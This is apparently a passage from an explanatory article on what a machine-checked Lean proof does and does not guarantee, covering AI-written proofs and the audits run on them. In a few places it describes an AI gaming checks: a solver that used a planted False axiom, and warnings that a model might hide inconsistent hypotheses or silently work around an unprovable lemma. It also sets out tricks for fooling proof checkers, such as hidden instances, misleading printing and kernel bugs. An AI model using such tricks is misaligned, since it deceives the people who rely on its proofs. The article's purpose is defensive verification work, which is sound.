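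The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that stores each theorem separately and checks its proof assuming the theorems it depends on. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved on 17 August, one of the agents warned the team that this was not yet a complete check. If the proof of theorem A uses theorem B and the proof of B uses A, each proof is valid assuming the other theorem, so a platform that checked them one at a time could mark both as proved when neither has been.

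The agent's message described a planned re-check. The team would download every proof, recompile it outside the platform, and compare each proved statement with the platform's version. They would also check that each proof used only the standard axioms and its declared dependencies, and that the dependencies were not circular. A kernel replay would follow. Anthropic's timeline marks the re-check as passed.

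Anthropic ran and reported these checks itself, but it published the whole proof, so others can repeat them. Kevin Buzzard reviewed the proof and said that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The axiom list also distinguishes this proof from the few lines by Trail of Bits that "proved" the same theorem, because their axiom list included an extra axiom from native evaluation.

The August check came before Lean 4.34.0 fixed the three bugs that Daniel Selsam reported. A proof that wasn't written to exploit these bugs is unlikely to have triggered them, but checking the proof again with current kernels would remove the doubt.

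### OpenAI's October manuscripts

Much less has been published about such checks on the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI has warned that proofs without a Lean version may contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

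Press coverage of the release mentions no axiom lists and no replay by anyone outside OpenAI, although the repository may contain axiom lists. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* described the claims as not independently verified. A group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish the work but stressed that its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

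OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof has almost certainly had more outside checking, through its use as a test in Lean Kernel Arena. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the problem, has described the problem as apparently solved but says the proof still needs analysis and verification.

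## What do a clean audit and an accepted replay leave unproved?

If comparator accepts a proof with the official kernel and an up-to-date nanoda both turned on, and only Lean's three standard axioms allowed, then the formal statement in the challenge file follows from those axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. The exceptions are if the two kernels share a fault or someone has combined a separate fault in each. The guarantee applies to one term in Lean's core language, and does not cover whether that term expresses what the reader wanted to know or how a program behaves when run.

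In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separated two questions. "Is it a theorem?" is a formal question that a simple independent checker can answer. "What theorem is it?" is an informal question that no machine can settle, because answering it requires comparing a formula with what somebody had in mind. A person has to read the statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use in turn, and any remaining assumptions, but can skip every lemma and definition that occurs only in the proof.

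For Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a person still has to read one short statement and a handful of definitions. Pollack thought this was no harder than the same task for an ordinary proof. That is probably right for Fermat's theorem, but a statement about fluid flow or a file format can depend on far more definitions.

### Definitions that surprise the reader

A familiar name can have an unexpected definition. For example, Mathlib's whole-number logarithm takes the base first, so `Nat.log 2 8` is 3 and `Nat.log 8 2` is 0. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements, includes instructions to judge the translations by the definitions, even when the symbols look the same as those in the problem.

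An unusual definition is sometimes harmless. One of the paper's exercises is to prove that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. The formal version uses natural numbers, as the faulty FormalMath problem did, and Lean rounds negative differences of natural numbers up to 0. But n² is at least 1 when n is odd, so the difference is never negative and the statement is faithful.

Authors often discover a wrong definition when a proof fails. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022), which describes a large set theory project, reports that a few supposedly trivial lemmas could not be proved because the definitions described something else, such as the restriction of a relation instead of a function. The researchers were surprised that they had proved neighbouring results with the wrong definitions. If a model writes the whole proof, it may work around a lemma it can't prove without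 telling anyone, so nobody learns that a definition might be wrong.

### The same symbols with a different meaning

In Lean, the meaning of `+` depends on which instance the elaborator finds to define addition for the type in question. In the discussion that Limperg started, Wieser pointed out that he could prove 2 + 2 = 5 by hiding, somewhere in a million lines of code, an instance that defines the sum of any two natural numbers as 5. The kernel would correctly accept the theorem, and the axiom list would be clean.

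The difference shows up in the core term. Here are the two versions of addition, slightly simplified:

```
ordinary:  HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 2 2
altered:   HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (instHAdd Nat alwaysFive) 2 2
```

Lean's editor would normally display both as `2 + 2`. Comparator would detect the change if the trusted statement used ordinary addition. Someone with only the model's file would have to notice it themselves.

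Kevin Buzzard was not very worried about altered notation, because the statement of a theorem like Fermat's is short and a person can check it. Wieser replied that instances are harder to check, because the chain of instances behind a statement often runs to thousands of lines.

Geoffrey Irving, another participant, suggested restating the theorem from first principles. Martin Dvořák sketched how to do this for Fermat's theorem. He defined his own natural numbers, addition, multiplication and powers in a few lines, then derived his own version of the theorem from the suspect one. The derivation needs lemmas showing that his addition agrees with the file's, which nobody could prove if the file's `+` always returned 5. This works well when the statement needs only a few basic definitions, but restating a theorem about modern geometry would be a large project.

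### Pollack-inconsistency

A proof assistant can also print a correct theorem in a misleading way. Freek Wiedijk called a system Pollack-consistent if it can "correctly parse formulas that it printed itself" (quoted by Kubota on a mailing list). A Pollack-inconsistent system can print a theorem that becomes a different statement when someone types it back in.

*Stateless HOL* (Wiedijk, 2011) describes an experimental version of HOL Light that lets users undo definitions. Wiedijk defined X as 0, undid the definition and then defined X as 1. The system now displayed both X = 0 and X = 1 as theorems. It did not allow them to be combined into 0 = 1, because the kernel identifies each constant by its definition as well as its name and so treated the two as different constants. The logic was sound, but anyone reading the screen would see a contradiction. Wiedijk suggested that the printing code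 could compare each constant with its current definition and display something like "obsolete theorem" if they differed, but he did not implement this.

The trick also works with a variable's name. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) starts from the harmless statement that some number n is greater than t:

```
∃ n. t < n
```

Some proof assistants let a user replace t with a variable whose name is the string `n<0 ∧ 0`. The kernel treats the whole string as one name, but the screen shows this:

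```
∃ n. n<0 ∧ 0 < n
```

The system now appears to have proved that some number is both below and above zero. Changing the parser can have a similar effect. Schmalz noted on the Isabelle mailing list that a user can configure Isabelle's parser to read "False" as "True".

Lean is especially exposed because users can change its syntax and how it prints theorems. *Future work and open issues*, a chapter of ammkrn's handbook, explains that these features helped make large projects possible but conflict with Pollack-consistency. To print theorems in their familiar form, an external checker would have to reproduce Lean's system of macros and custom syntax, and users would then have to trust all of that code. Users could instead do without a printer and trust the parser that reads the statement, but a Lean file can change the parser too.

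With raw printing, the external checker ignores the file's notation and prints the core term with its own simple code, so the name `alwaysFive` would appear in the example above. De Moura noted in the 2023 discussion that an external checker for Lean 3 already had its own printer. Raw output is hard to read, however, and an attacker would choose a less conspicuous name than `alwaysFive`, so the reader still has to look up what each name refers to. The printer must also mark where each name begins and ends, or a variable called `n<0 ∧ 0` could make the output misleading.

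### Hypotheses that contradict each other

A statement can be displayed correctly, with every symbol in its usual sense, and still be worthless. This Lean theorem claims that a number equals its own successor:

```
theorem equals_next (n : Nat) (low : n < 3) (high : 5 < n) : n = n + 1 := by
  omega
```

No number is both below 3 and above 5, so the hypotheses contradict each other, as they did in the faulty CombiBench problem. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, finds the contradiction and completes the proof. The theorem is true, but it doesn't apply to any number.

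`#print axioms` cannot reveal the problem, because an axiom is a separate declaration that the proof uses by name, whereas `low` and `high` are part of the theorem's statement. In the core language they are inputs to the proof, so anyone using the theorem must supply proofs of both. Nobody can do that, so the contradiction does not affect other theorems.

A contradictory axiom is more dangerous than contradictory hypotheses but easier to find. *Graph2Tac* (2024), which describes a system that learns to write Coq proofs, reports that a package in its test set contained an axiom called `skip_axiom`, which states `False`. One version of the solver used this axiom to prove 192 of 500 test theorems. `Print Assumptions` would list `skip_axiom` for each of those proofs, but it would not reveal contradictory hypotheses in a theorem's statement.

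People also make this mistake without computers. The logician Raymond Smullyan wrote a series of puzzles about asylums and proved that in the last one all the doctors are insane and all the patients are sane. According to *An Impossible Asylum* (2021), the automatic prover Vampire later derived a contradiction from that puzzle's hypotheses in about 200 lines. Smullyan's conclusion follows from the hypotheses, but they contradict each other, so no such asylum can exist.

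In Lean, a hypothesis can be declared away from the theorem that uses it. Rute warned in December 2025 that an AI could make a proof look believable by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, although he thought such tricks had been rare so far. The `#check` command prints the statement with all its hypotheses, which helps if nobody has tampered with the printing.

The best test is to prove that something satisfies the hypotheses. If the intended condition in `equals_next` had been n < 9, the number 6 would work. An author who looks for such a number and can't find one has a reason to reread the statement. A prover can also be asked to derive `False` from the hypotheses alone, as happened with the asylum. If it succeeds, the hypotheses are contradictory, but if it fails, they may still be. Neither test shows that the hypotheses are the right ones, since a condition that only the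 number 6 satisfies would pass both.

Dafny can do part of this automatically. Dafny's developers give the example of a method, `Find`, that has a contract but no body. The contract requires the returned position to be strictly between `start` and `end`. A caller searches the list [42, 43] for 43 with limits 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no result can satisfy the contract, and Dafny verifies the caller's claim that the element found is 42.

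With `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, Dafny warns about this claim, and the warning concerns the caller. `Find` has no body to verify, and its contract can be satisfied when the limits are further apart, so the problem might go unnoticed until somebody calls the method with bad limits. The option can also miss contradictions, so a run without warnings does not prove that the assumptions are consistent.

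### What a verified program still relies on

A theorem about a program covers only the properties it mentions, for the program as the logic defines it. The program people run also depends on a compiler, a runtime, an operating system and hardware. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested how much this matters and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

The target was lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, written and verified by ten AI agents. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left its input unchanged in both directions, so it is useful only together with lean-zip's other proofs, which cover parts of the compression format.

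Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to C code, then asked Claude to find faults. Gopinathan did not tell Claude that the program had been verified, in case that made it give up early. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105.8 million times and found four inputs that crashed it.

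One fault was in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP file's header gives the size of the compressed data, and the reader requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file to stop a service from working (denial of service). The ordinary `unzip` program checks the header first. No theorem was false, because nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.

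The other fault was a heap overflow in Lean's own runtime, which let a program write past the end of the memory it had reserved. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. Computers usually calculate this sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. For the largest possible n, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then let the program read far more than that into them. This could affect any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of a read, however thoroughly its author had verified it.

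The fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified application code. Gopinathan calls this the remarkable result and compares it with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Over 100 million runs without a memory fault are good evidence that the proofs were worth having, though fuzzing can't show that no faults remain. The test also shows that an attacker would look for faults in the code around the proofs.

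### Checkers that are out of date or altered

Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records the repair of the overflow on 14 April. The runtime now reports that it is out of memory, and extra checks on related calculations turn similar overflows into crashes. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) records the same repair on the same day for projects still using the older version.

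Projects usually pin their versions by recording exactly which release of Lean and which revision of each library they use. Pinning lets other people repeat a check with the same software and prevents a library update from quietly changing a definition that a theorem uses. But it also preserves bugs, so a project pinned to 4.28.0 keeps the runtime overflow, and even 4.28.1 has the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof".

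A judge can avoid much of this conflict by pinning the Lean version that builds the proof and checking the export file with current kernels. The exporter still has to match the project's Lean version, as *Comparator* requires, and a newer kernel may occasionally reject an old file for a harmless reason. If the judge records the kernel versions with the verdict, later readers can see which repairs the check included.

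An untrusted file can change how `#print axioms` behaves, and someone could also alter the checker itself, or a compiled library, before the user downloads it. Pinning the version may not detect this, because an altered program can have the same version number.

Rebuilding the checker and library from source removes the need to trust whoever compiled the download. If the copy of the source is genuine, the result corresponds to code people can read. That code may still contain bugs, and the user still has to trust the compiler that does the rebuilding. The rebuild must also take place on a machine that has never run the suspect file.

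Pollack also suggested that if a proof checker is written in a standard language, people can compile it with different compilers and run it on different operating systems and processors. He thought it "incredible" that independent platforms would produce the same error. This protects against a faulty compiler or processor, but not against a bug in the checker itself, which would give the same wrong answer on every platform.

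### The assumptions in Lean's manual

Lean's manual lists what a user still has to assume after the strictest check it recommends, which is comparator with external kernels. The table gives the manual's five assumptions, with ways in which each could fail:

| Assumption | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic is sound | The rules or the standard axioms contradict each other | Carneiro's consistency proof, which does not directly cover two features of Lean 4 |
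| Comparator's own code is correct | A bug, or an altered copy, compares the wrong statement or ignores a kernel's verdict | A current version, built from source |
| The sandbox is secure | The submission escapes and changes the challenge or the checkers | Building the submission on another machine |
| No bug affects all the kernels at once | The kernels share a mistake | More kernels with less in common, all up to date |
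| The trusted statement contains no human error or misleading presentation | A definition, an instance or a set of hypotheses is not what the reader thinks | Reading the definitions, raw printing, and an example that satisfies the hypotheses |

The manual's June 2026 wording assumes that no single bug affects every kernel. That is slightly too narrow, because a month later Kumar's proof got past two kernels by using a different bug in each. The assumption should be that no single proof can fool every kernel.

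The list omits compilers and runtimes because it concerns theorems. Anyone who wants to run a verified program has to add them to it, along with everything the specification leaves out, such as how much memory the program may request.
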